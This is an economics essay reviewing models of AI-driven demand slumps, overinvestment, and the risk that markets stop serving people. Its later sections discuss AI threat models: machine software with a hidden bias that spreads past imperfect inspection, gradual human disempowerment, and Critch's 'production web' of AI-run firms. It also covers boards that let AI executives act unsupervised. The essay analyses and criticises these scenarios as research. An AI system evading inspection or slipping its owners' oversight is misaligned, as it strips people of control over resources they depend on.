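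*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Albrecht 2026) is probably the best of the economists' replies, and it starts from the same accounting. Albrecht notes that if labor's share of income fell from 56% to 46%, the missing ten points would go to capital owners, who would consume some and save the rest, and the savings would finance investment. In the scenario itself, technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, so consumer spending would have to collapse while investment booms, and GDP can't rise if every kind of spending is falling.

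This is a good objection to the phrase, but it doesn't rule out a slump. Output equals income at any level of output, as it did in 1933, when both were much lower. That equality therefore doesn't show that owners will spend what workers used to.

Albrecht's second argument is that prices act as a brake. When AI makes something cheaper, customers have money left over for other things. He accepts that downward spirals sometimes happen, but thinks anyone predicting one needs a specific reason why the brake would fail. Two possible reasons are that wages tend to fall slowly and that falling prices make debts harder to repay, which matters in a scenario involving mortgages.

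He also argues that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at caring for patients. Using AI to replace an hour of human care then means giving up coding that would take a person ten hours, while a person who provides that care gives up only one hour of coding. This is correct, but people could still earn very little for the work. If an hour of AI time costs $1 and provides as much care as ten hours of human work, nobody will pay a human carer more than ten cents an hour, so people will keep their wages only if AI time stays expensive.

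According to Lichtenberg, Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that replacing white-collar workers would take vastly more computing power than firms use now. The extra demand would raise the price of computing, and once it cost more than a worker, firms would stop replacing people. Flight also noted that job postings for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier. The postings are weak evidence about 2028, but the cost of computing does limit how fast a spiral could go, at least until companies build more data centers.

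Flight added that the scenario works only if labor income collapses and owners spend none of their profits. That is a bit too strong, since owners would only need to spend and invest noticeably less of each dollar than workers did.

### When owners save more than firms invest

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas illustrates how far demand could fall with a hypothetical island where 100 workers and 10 owners eat only fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 of each per day. Machines take over the fishing, then the coconut picking, and the workers lose their wages. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle and nobody builds more.

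Imas then gives a numerical example of a less extreme economy. Workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. People also spend $38 regardless of income, and total output is $100. After AI arrives, labor's share drops to 5%. Goods get 30% cheaper, but people already have most of what they want, so their fixed spending rises only to $40. The average amount people spend from each extra dollar falls from 62 cents to about 24, and output falls by 48%.

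In this version owners' savings disappear, which is a very strong assumption, so Imas adds investment. If firms were investing 15% of output before AI, they would have to invest more than 50% afterward to keep output at $100. If interest rates can't fall far enough to bring about that much investment, output drops to about $37.

Whether firms could invest so much depends on what the machines make. If they make only fish and coconuts, nobody will want more machines. But if they can make more machines, as in the robot loop, there could be plenty of demand in the economy while workers still get nothing.

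Imas concludes that AI probably won't make the economy shrink, because that would require labor's share of income to fall enormously, rich people to stop finding new things to want, and governments to do nothing about it. But he thinks weak demand could hold growth below forecasts based on technology alone.

The effect of automation also depends on how the central bank responds. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers spend everything they earn, while capitalists, the richest 10%, enjoy owning wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%, and the economy could eventually produce 10% more. But if the central bank leaves the interest rate unchanged, output falls by about 7%.

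This happens because workers spend their whole income, so any shortfall in demand has to come from capital income. Capitalists' spending and firms' investment both depend on total capital income, and with an unchanged interest rate they support the same total as before. Capital's share of income has risen from 40% to 43%, so output has to shrink until 43% of the new amount equals 40% of the old.

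If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. Workers' consumption falls at first but ends up higher than it began, because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. This policy faces two difficulties. Full employment initially requires lower real wages, and since money wages are slow to fall, prices have to rise. Later, the interest rate needed to maintain full employment could fall below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest subsidizing employment to help with both, and stress that they are not predicting a slump.

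### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that companies wouldn't stop mass layoffs even if they could see that the layoffs would ruin their customers, because each company keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but shares the lost sales with its competitors.

Suppose *N* identical firms each pay workers a wage *w* per job, and AI can do the job at a cost *c*. Replacing a worker saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Automating a job also has an integration cost, which rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to *k* for the hardest.

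The laid-off worker recovers a fraction *η* of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on this industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

in sales. The firm that made the layoff loses only *ℓ*/*N* of this. It keeps automating until the next job's integration cost equals *s* − *ℓ*/*N*, which means automating a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs. If all the firms decided together to maximize their combined profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

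In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half of their income in the industry, and laid-off workers recover 30% of the income they lose. If the wage is $100, each layoff saves the employer $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. Suppose *k* is also $100.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Workers' income lost | Profit gained per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 24.5% | $6.13 |
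| 2 | 52.5% | 36.8% | $4.59 |
| 7 | 65% | 45.5% | $1.63 |
| Very many | 70% | 49% | $0 |

A monopolist automates 35% of jobs, which is also what the firms would choose together. When a very large number of firms compete, they automate 70% and end up with no more profit than when they started. No firm can avoid this by holding back, because it would still lose sales from the other firms' layoffs. Foreseeing this doesn't help either, because automating 70% is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

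A basic income or a tax on profits doesn't change this choice, because neither affects what a firm gains by automating one more job. A tax of $35 on each automated job would bring the competitors back to 35%.

The baseline model assumes that owners spend none of their profit in the industry, so its sales fall by the $70 saved on each job. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, owners' spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With seven firms and owners who spend half of their profits in the industry, the share of jobs automated falls from 65% to about 61%. But the model still has only one industry, so it leaves out the sale that a boatyard or a builder gains when an owner buys a yacht or a data center. They say that adding more industries would make the problem worse, because laid-off workers would cut their spending everywhere. That seems right about the workers, but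 owners' spending and investment would also reach the other industries.

A bigger problem is that the model measures everybody's gains and losses in money. Each firm produces the same amount however many jobs it automates, so when demand falls, the price drops until everything sells. Customers gain from the lower price what firms lose in revenue, but the model's measure of surplus counts only profits and workers' money incomes. If the industry's workers were its only customers, they would buy its whole output at the lower price and end up with as many goods as before. They lose out in the model because outside customers, whose incomes haven't fallen, can now buy a larger share of the output.

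Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a version of this when they consider AI that produces more per job than a person does. In their model, better AI widens the gap, but they note that lower prices let each dollar buy more, so their measure understates the gains in real consumption. They say the result is "not a claim that higher AI productivity reduces total welfare on net."

So their model gives good reason to think that competing firms might automate faster than is good for their own profits. For output to fall as well, something has to stop prices and wages from adjusting, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model. To test whether firms are automating too fast, the paper suggests looking for industries where mass layoffs come with falling profits, but it says layoffs haven't yet been large or fast enough to show this.

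### Other ways automation could lower output

Output can also fall without a shortage of demand. Casey Barkan's *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) models a firm that is the only seller of goods and the only employer. The firm has a fixed amount of equipment, which it can combine with workers or run automatically. As AI improves, nothing changes until automatic production passes a threshold, and then the firm quickly gets rid of all its workers. With Barkan's numbers, output falls from about 100 units to 60, but profit rises because the firm no longer pays about 46 in wages. If AI keeps improving, output recovers and eventually passes its old level.

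The firm in this model sells everything it makes. It produces less because that is more profitable, and the workers it lays off have no other employer to go to. In a real economy a second firm could hire them, so the result depends on an extreme lack of competition. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, a monopolist shows the most restraint in automating.

Kotlikoff describes a slower decline, based on *Robots Are Us*, a model he built with Seth Benzell, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs. In the model, young people earn wages, partly by writing software, and their savings for old age pay for the economy's equipment. When software starts to last longer, programmers do well at first, but then old code builds up and new programmers have to compete with it. Wages fall, young people save less, and the economy can't replace its equipment. In a simulation that Imas reports, national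 income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started, while the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

Kotlikoff presents the problem in *Robots Are Us* as weak demand limiting supply, but the model has too little saving. Hobson thought there was too much, so the two theories call for different remedies. Giving income to people who will spend it helps in a demand slump but makes things worse in *Robots Are Us*. Imas suggests a national investment fund in which everyone gets a share they can't sell, which would support both spending and saving.

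### What US data show

Labor's share of US income appears to be falling. Lichtenberg quotes Bank of America Institute analysts, who wrote in February 2026 that recent productivity gains had gone to corporate profits while labor income fell steadily as a share of GDP.

Economists disagree about the long-run trend, however. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas told Patel that changes in accounting might explain the apparent decline of recent decades. Trammell added that no product is fully automated yet if you count the workers throughout its supply chain. Even for computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the income.

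Labor's share of income has fallen, but consumers still do most of the economy's spending, and GDP has kept growing. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, their share is closer to a quarter, though such surveys tend to miss some of what rich people buy. Either figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that owners spend nothing. But if Moody's is closer to the truth, consumer spending depends heavily on people who own a lot of shares, and a stock market crash could reduce it quickly.

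A demand shortage severe enough to matter would show up as idle factories, unemployment and falling output. The US economy in late 2026 looks more like what the economic historian Robert Allen calls Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels. As Lichtenberg describes it, British output per person rose in the late 18th and early 19th centuries while wages stagnated. Firms had no lasting trouble finding buyers, but most of the gains went to owners of capital. Lower interest rates can help when firms can't sell what they make, but they do much less for people who can't afford goods that others are still buying.

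## Investing too much and consuming too little

Secular stagnation is a problem only when firms won't invest everything that people save. Even if firms do invest it all and everyone who wants a job has one, people could still be saving too much. Economists call this overaccumulation, which means that people could consume more at every date if they invested less.

### The golden rule

The American economist Edmund Phelps worked out in 1961 how much saving is too much. He used a growth model by Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, in which people save a fixed share of output and firms turn it into machines and buildings. More capital means more output, but because the number of workers is limited, each extra machine adds less than the one before, while needing the same upkeep.

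Suppose capital earns a third of national income, and the economy needs new investment worth 10% of its capital stock each year to keep pace. Investment worth 7% of the stock replaces what wears out, and the other 3% equips a growing and more productive workforce. If people save a share *s* of output *Y*, the capital stock *K* settles where *sY* = 0.1*K*. Long-run output is then proportional to √*s*, and consumption to (1 − *s*)√*s*. The table sets output at a saving rate of one third to 100.

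| Saving rate | Capital per $1 of yearly output | Output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.00 | 77 | 62 |
| 33.3% | $3.33 | 100 | 67 |
| 60% | $6.00 | 134 | 54 |
| 90% | $9.00 | 164 | 16 |
| 100% | $10.00 | 173 | 0 |

Raising the saving rate from one third to 60% increases output by about 34% but reduces consumption by about 20%. At the higher rate, an extra $100 of capital adds only about $5.60 to yearly output but costs $10 a year to maintain.

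Phelps showed that long-run consumption is highest when the saving rate equals capital's share of income. At that rate, the return on capital, after wear and tear, equals the economy's growth rate. In the example both are 3%. He called this the golden rule because each generation saves the share of income it would want other generations to save, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Edmund Phelps's Contributions to Macroeconomics* (2006) explains.

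Saving less than the golden rule rate isn't clearly a mistake. If people in the example go from saving 20% to saving a third, their consumption drops from 62 to 52 before it climbs to 67, so the people alive at the time give up consumption for a benefit that mostly goes to others. But if they go from saving 60% to saving a third, consumption jumps from 54 to 89 and then drifts down to 67, which is still above 54, so everybody gains. Economists call an economy dynamically inefficient when a gain like this is available.

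### Why a market might not correct it

In *National Debt in a Neoclassical Growth Model* (1965), Diamond showed that a competitive economy can settle past the golden rule even without monopolies, pollution or other common market failures. In his model, people work when young, retire when old, and leave nothing to their children. They can provide for old age only by lending their savings to firms, so they keep investing however little the firms' machines earn.

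An economy can invest too much even when everyone saves sensibly. Suppose that machines last one generation, workers receive two thirds of output, and they save 60% of their wages. Investment is then 40% of output, more than capital's share of one third. But a worker who saved less would just be poorer in retirement.

If each generation supported its retired parents directly, as workers do through many public pension systems, the economy would need fewer machines and everyone could consume more. Private contracts can't arrange this, because today's workers would need a promise from people who haven't been born. This is the case mentioned earlier, in which the first welfare theorem fails because one generation follows another without end.

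### Do rich countries invest too much?

Comparing the return on capital with the growth rate gives different answers depending on which return is used. US Treasury bills earned an average of 0.3% a year after inflation between 1926 and 1986, well below the growth rate, which suggests overaccumulation. Company accounts indicated a return of about 10%, which suggests the opposite.

Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989), in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*, avoided this problem by comparing capital income (profits, interest and rent before subtracting depreciation) with investment. If capital income always exceeds investment by some margin, owners take more out of the capital stock than they put in, and the economy is efficient. The economy is inefficient if investment always exceeds capital income, because the capital stock then permanently reduces consumption. They also showed that low interest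 rates on safe assets prove little about efficiency, because people accept a low return to avoid the risk that their capital loses value.

The United States passed easily, with capital income exceeding investment by more than 8% of national product in every year from 1929 to 1985. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan passed in every year from 1960 to 1984. Japan invested 28% of national product in 1984, much more than the United States, but its capital income was 38%.

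Abel and his coauthors partly acknowledged a weakness in these results. Some of the capital income recorded in the accounts is rent on land, which nobody produced by investing. They put land rents at about 5% of US income and thought them too small to change the result.

In *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, Geerolf (2018) used each country's own land data and estimated Japan's land rents at about 17% of GDP. Subtracting that from Japan's 38% in 1984 leaves about 21%, less than the 28% it invested. Geerolf also removed the part of self-employed people's income that pays for their work, since much of what a doctor with a private practice earns is really a wage. After these changes, no advanced economy clearly passed the test, and Japan and South Korea clearly failed it.

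An economy that doesn't pass the test isn't necessarily inefficient. The test is inconclusive if capital income exceeds investment in some years and falls short in others, as Geerolf found for most countries. He also cautioned that South Korea may still have been building up its capital, while the test is meant for economies that have finished doing so.

Market power can make an efficient economy look as if it has too much capital. Ball and Mankiw (2021) point out in *Market Power in Neoclassical Growth Models* that a firm with few competitors holds back on new equipment, because producing more would force it to cut its prices. It might refuse to pay more than $10 a year for a machine that adds $15 worth of output. Capital income and interest rates then understate what investment is worth to society.

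Market power also has the opposite effect. Monopoly profits show up as capital income even though investment didn't produce them, so Geerolf treats market power as a reason to suspect even more overaccumulation. Ball and Mankiw correct for both effects. They assume that US firms charge 20% more than the cost of producing one more unit. Firms buy from other firms that do the same, so the markup builds up to 50% for the economy as a whole. They also assume that the stock market values firms at twice what it would cost to replace their capital. Their corrections raise the measured return on capital from 6% to 8.5%, compared with growth of about 3%.

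The United States would have to be very far from these assumptions to be past the golden rule. In their calculations, the corrected return stays above 4% for every combination of markups and stock market values they consider plausible. That is good evidence against overaccumulation in the United States, but it doesn't settle whether Japan or South Korea, where investment has been much higher, has overaccumulated.

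### China's investment share

China is the most important current case. It invested about 40% of its GDP in 2024, compared with roughly a quarter for the world. Household consumption was also about 40% of GDP, a much smaller share than in the United States.

Overaccumulation depends on how investment compares with capital's share of income, so these figures alone don't show it. Workers receive a little over half of China's income, so capital receives 45% at most, and less after subtracting land rents. That puts China close to the point where investment equals capital's income. A country that is catching up has good reason to invest heavily for a while, and the economists Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Yingyi Qian estimated in 2006 that capital in China was still earning about 20% a year. But growth has slowed a lot since then, and countries tend to build the best projects first, so returns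 may now be lower.

The problem is easiest to see in housing. A 2017 survey by researchers at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics in Chengdu found that about a fifth of China's urban homes were empty. Some of this comes from building the wrong things, since China could have invested just as much and built more hospitals and fewer apartments.

Chinese households also didn't simply choose this investment share. Weak pensions and health insurance gave them reasons to save, and for many years state banks paid them little interest and lent at low rates to state companies and local governments. Soviet planners held consumption down more directly by giving priority to heavy industry. In both countries, the people who decided how much to invest mostly weren't the ones who had to consume less.

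### What full automation changes

The golden rule depends on each extra machine adding less output than the one before, which happens because workers are scarce. If machines can do all the work, a new machine no longer needs a worker, so doubling the number of machines can double output, at least until land, energy or minerals run short.

Suppose every $100 of machines produces $30 of output a year, and $10 worth of machines wears out each year. If owners save a share *s* of output, the economy grows at 0.3*s* − 0.1 a year. Saving 50% gives growth of 5% a year, and saving 90% gives 17%. The table shows yearly consumption starting from $100 of machines, with growth compounding continuously.

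| Year | Saving 50% | Saving 90% | Saving 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15 | $3 | $0.30 |
| 10 | $25 | $16 | $2 |
| 20 | $41 | $90 | $15 |
| 30 | $67 | $492 | $111 |
| 50 | $183 | $14,744 | $5,687 |

People who save 90% start with a fifth of the consumption of people who save 50%. Their annual consumption catches up after about 13 years, and their total consumption catches up after about 20. Saving 99% overtakes saving 90% after about 85 years. However much people already save, saving a little more (short of 100%) always lets them consume more eventually, so there is no golden-rule savings rate.

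The usual test of dynamic efficiency, whether capital income exceeds investment, doesn't help either. Without wages, all output is capital income, so an economy passes as long as people consume some steady share of output, even a tenth of one percent. Such an economy would be efficient in the technical sense, because nobody could consume more now without somebody consuming less later. An economy would fail the test only if people consumed nothing at all, as in the robot loop from von Neumann's model. Dynamic efficiency is therefore much less reassuring in an automated economy than in today's.

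If land or energy is scarce, diminishing returns return and so does the golden rule, but with a much higher saving rate. Suppose machines earn 80% of income and owners of land and energy earn the rest. The golden rule is then to save 80% of income. Saving 90% instead would make long-run output 60% higher and consumption 20% lower. So an automated economy could also overaccumulate in the ordinary sense once it began to reach physical limits.

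### Who would keep putting off consumption?

A planner who cared equally about everyone who will ever live might invest too much and leave people too little to consume. *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program* (Chakravarty, 1960) examined a plan by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen to maximize total satisfaction over an endless future, with output proportional to capital. Giving up a meal today means losing one meal, but the extra capital yields a little more every year forever. By that reasoning, it is never worth consuming more than the minimum.

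As in the turnpike theorems, a planner with a fixed end date would save for most of the period and have people consume heavily near the end. A later end date postpones that consumption. With no end date, it never comes, and people live at the minimum forever. Chakravarty noted that this gives them the least satisfaction of any plan, although each step toward it looked like an improvement.

Koopmans found a similar result in an economy with ordinary diminishing returns, and called it the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge." It arose because the population was growing, so a later splurge would benefit more people. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, proposes ruling out any plan in which consumption ever falls. This removes the reason to save for a splurge, since consumption would have to fall afterward. But Shiell's solution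 has later generations keep to the golden rule, so it doesn't carry over to an economy without one.

Economists more often respond by discounting the future, as Rendall describes in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*. Whether or not a planner should be impatient, most people are, and this limits how much they save. Suppose an owner in the automated economy gets the same satisfaction from every doubling of consumption. If she values next year's satisfaction 15% less than this year's, she does best to save 50%. With a 3% discount she saves 90%, and with 0.3% she saves 99%. With a 20% discount she only replaces worn-out machines, and if she is more impatient than that, she lets them run down.

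Like impatience, diminishing satisfaction can keep people from postponing consumption forever. Some owners might get half as much satisfaction from each doubling of their consumption as from the last. Even if they were perfectly patient, they would save only two thirds of output, because they would expect to be so rich later that extra consumption would hardly matter to them. Tinbergen's result depended on the satisfaction from extra consumption falling off slowly.

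Physical limits can also end the postponement of consumption. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) models an economy where output is proportional to capital but resources are limited. In this model, very patient people invest first, reach the largest possible capital stock in a finite time, and then consume at a steady level. Very impatient people stop investing.

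So ordinary owners probably wouldn't choose a path with almost no consumption. That choice is more likely to come from institutions that don't get hungry or old, such as a fund with a rule to reinvest everything, a government competing for military power, or a company whose managers care only about its size. These institutions could start small, like the automated research fund described earlier. If the owners of 1% of the machines save 90% while everyone else saves 50%, the first group will own half of all the machines after about 38 years. The owners who want to consume least would then make more and more of the economy's investment decisions.

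Workers would have less and less influence over how much the economy invests. In the example, owners need to save only a third of output to replace worn-out machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* defines "breakaway" as the point where saving from machine income can pay for further automation even if workers save nothing. In that model, more automation can strengthen breakaway even when it lowers output, because it moves income toward the owners of machines.

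Workers might not get the later consumption either. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy that produces data as a byproduct of its work, and the data makes machines better at more tasks. When the model includes investment in new capital, growth becomes explosive while wages stagnate in the long run. People who consumed less to help pay for the machines would then be rewarded only if they owned some of them.

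### The AI investment boom

The current boom in AI investment is large, but much smaller than these examples. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. That equals about 2.4% of US GDP in 2025, although some of the money goes to other countries and some pays for things other than AI.

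The effect on GDP is much smaller, because GDP doesn't include imports and most of the equipment comes from abroad. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, from November 2026, that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% counting the stock market boom that came with it. Even if the whole 0.3% had come in a single year of 2.5% GDP growth, it would have been about an eighth of that growth.

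Total US private investment is a little under a fifth of GDP, while capital income is about a third. Given that gap, investing another few percent of GDP in data centers wouldn't raise investment above the golden-rule level, unless land rents and monopoly profits are much larger than most economists think.

Any industry that needs expensive equipment spends money before it has the sales to justify it, and AI companies are doing so now. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they were spending more than their businesses brought in. In 1847, Britain spent around 7% of its national income on building railways. Many of the investors lost money, but passengers used the lines for generations.

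Investors in a failed project were trying to sell people something and guessed wrong, so the failure isn't evidence that the economy is detached from what people want. It would be more worrying if owners kept paying for new data centers long after the expected customers failed to appear, or if the customers were increasingly automated firms that didn't serve people either. For now, investors still seem to care about returns. Reuters listed doubts about the returns on AI spending among the causes of the Nasdaq stock index's 5.5% fall on November 5, 2026 (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*).

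## Whether markets and ownership keep AI producers serving people

Investors care about returns because they, or the people whose money they manage, eventually want to buy things. In a fully automated economy, AI systems might decide what to produce and where to invest. People would then have influence only through what they buy, what they own and how they vote. There is a good argument that people's purchases alone could largely keep AI producers serving them.

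### Prices in an economy without workers

In 1939 the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich worked out how a planner could get the most out of a set of factories. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies Kantorovich's mathematics to an economy with no people in production or management. The economy's goal is to maximize the value of what people consume, measured at the prices they pay.

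Shoppers' behavior shows what a car is worth to them, but few people shop for iron or engines, so the value of those goods is harder to determine. Kantorovich gave such goods a shadow price, the amount that one more unit would add to the value of consumption.

Suppose an economy has 100 tonnes of iron a day. An engine takes one tonne, and a car takes an engine and another tonne. Cars sell for $20,000, and the economy can make 50 a day. One more tonne of iron would make half a car, so a tonne of iron has a shadow price of $10,000, and so does an engine. At these prices, the engine maker and the carmaker both break even. Now suppose a mining robot takes three tonnes of iron to build and digs up only two before it wears out. It would cost $30,000 and bring in $20,000, so no profit-seeking firm would build it.

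Kantorovich's theorem, as McAllester presents it, is that a production plan is optimal exactly when shadow prices exist at which every process in use breaks even and no unused process would make a profit. "Optimal" here means that no small change in production would raise the value of consumption. A central planner and many competing AI firms could therefore reach the same plan, and a firm making engines wouldn't need to know or care what cars are for.

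The theorem is correct, but it covers less than it seems to. It considers only small changes, so the economy could miss a better plan that requires a big one. A product that nobody makes has no price in the model, so the theorem can hold even if firms have overlooked something people would love. The theorem also describes the economy at one moment and doesn't determine how much to invest. Finally, it assumes a fixed objective, so it no longer applies if the software that adjusts production starts optimizing for something other than what people pay for. McAllester leaves open whether this could happen as the economy evolves.

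The most important assumption is that people have money. All the firms in the example break even, so the $1 million a day that people pay for cars goes to whoever owns the iron. People can afford the cars if they own the iron, but if a company with no human owners has it, people have no income and the iron will go into whatever that company orders. McAllester sets fairness aside, but notes that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

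### Machines that make too many machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies a market where buyers don't fully know what a machine's software will do, unlike Kantorovich's planner, who knows exactly what every process does.

In the model, owners buy machines and decide how much electricity to give them. The total supply of electricity is fixed. The software in each machine first builds a certain number of new machines, copying itself onto each one, and then uses the remaining capacity to make consumer goods. When the economy is working well, each machine builds exactly one replacement.

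Suppose a copying error produces a variant that builds 1.01 replacements and slightly fewer consumer goods. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay anything for the variant's offspring. Its owner would then lose money by giving it enough electricity to build more than one replacement, so the variant gets less power and doesn't spread.

If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the variant's offspring sell for the normal price and get the normal amount of electricity. The ratio of variants to ordinary machines then grows by 1% per period, doubling in about 70 periods. A variant that starts as one machine in a million would make up half of all machines after about 1,400 periods.

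Ely and Szentes show that in their model, even excellent inspections fail to solve this problem unless they are perfect. Suppose buyers get a reading of how many machines the parent built. The reading can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with large errors rarer than small ones. An ordinary machine builds one machine, so its reading falls between 0.9 and 1.1. Only a reading above 1.1 shows that the parent is a variant, and buyers scrap all the offspring of any machine with such a reading.

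| Extra machines the variant builds | Chance that buyers catch it | Growth of the variant per period |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 2% | 2% | about 0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |

A variant with a tenth of the bias has a tenth of the advantage but only a hundredth of the risk of discovery. However precise the readings are, some bias is small enough to spread, so better inspection only slows the spread.

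Owners' desire for profit doesn't stop the spread either. When the economy is producing efficiently, a new machine sells for the same price as the consumer goods its builder could have made instead. An owner whose machine builds slightly too many machines therefore loses nothing.

The model has only one stable outcome, in which all the electricity goes to machines that build machines and people consume nothing. No variant can spread in that economy, because each machine has just enough power to replace itself.

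This is an extreme result, and it depends on several assumptions that real economies needn't meet.

The first is that measurement errors become steadily rarer as they get larger, with their probability falling smoothly to zero. If an error of 0.1 were as common as an error of 0.01, buyers would catch the 1% variant 5% of the time, and it would die out. The smooth decline is more realistic for most instruments, but the claim that any imperfection at all is fatal depends on it.

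Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading from its parent. A real manufacturer could average the records of 10,000 machines that run the same software. With the errors in the table, the average would be off by only about 0.04%, so a 1% bias would be obvious.

Inheritance is also a strong assumption. Firms usually install software from a master copy, so an error in one machine doesn't pass to the machines it builds. Inheritance is more plausible when AI systems help to train their successors, which Ely and Szentes mention as a present-day example.

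Finally, people in the model can unplug a machine but can't reprogram it. In the final state, electricity is free because nobody is using it to make anything that sells. Anyone who could write honest software, and recognize it afterward, could therefore run a machine at no cost and sell its output to people who have no other goods. Owners and regulators would probably notice the problem long before then, since consumption would be falling year after year.

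So the model's forecast of zero consumption is poor, but the model does show a real weakness in markets. Markets are good at eliminating machines that lose a lot of money, but much worse at eliminating a small bias toward growth that costs each owner almost nothing and passes from one generation of machines to the next.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without any copying errors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improves slowly and no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six premises:

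1. The economy, the state and culture now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want.
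4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread from one system to another. For example, companies can use their wealth to change the law, which makes them wealthier still.
6. If all these systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

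The second premise is the most original. Workers can strike or refuse to join a harmful industry, and most consumers have money to spend because they work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do either. Oil states offer a rough test, with mixed results. Saudi Arabia taxes its citizens lightly and doesn't let them elect a national government, while Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one.

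Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace human workers with AI. AI can make decisions faster than managers, and copying an AI system costs far less than training a person. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers. People who expect a machine to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which makes replacing them easier.

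"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and GDP would be high, but AI systems direct a growing share of the economy toward things that don't matter to people. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Korinek identified this danger in his model of competing human and machine populations.

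*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies adopt software that first advises managers and then replaces them. Companies that refuse fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start trading mostly with each other. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Workers get generous retirement packages, and the web sells people plentiful goods at very low prices.

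The low prices make the web hard to stop, because antitrust regulators look for harm to consumers and don't find any. Boards of directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run down, because the machines don't need them.

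Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand regular reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more of the web and their economies boom, so the strict countries give in. The ending is the same each time because the pressure to produce more and faster doesn't depend on who takes which step. The stories show why fixing one company or one AI system might not be enough, though they aren't evidence that any of this will happen.

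### Why shareholders might still be in charge

The production web story is weakest where it moves from companies competing to produce to companies pursuing nothing else. Critics have pointed out that a company run by an AI loyal to its shareholders would also automate everything, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. Competition might dictate how such a company runs its factories, but its owners would still decide what to do with the profits. If oxygen were running out, the shareholders would want oxygen, and a loyal AI manager would work as hard to secure it as it had to secure steel. The story therefore seems to depend on AI managers already ignoring their owners, which would be a serious problem but not one caused mainly by competition.

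One concern is that AI producers could gradually become less loyal to their owners. Suppose a board meets its AI chief executive every week and finds that the meetings slow the company down. It switches to monthly meetings, and then lets the AI decide alone. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but a company that did so first would risk falling behind its competitors. Without oversight, small errors could add up. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted, only 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions. This assumes that the errors all push in the same direction and are never corrected. A yearly review might be enough to stop them from adding up, but competing companies would be tempted to skip it.

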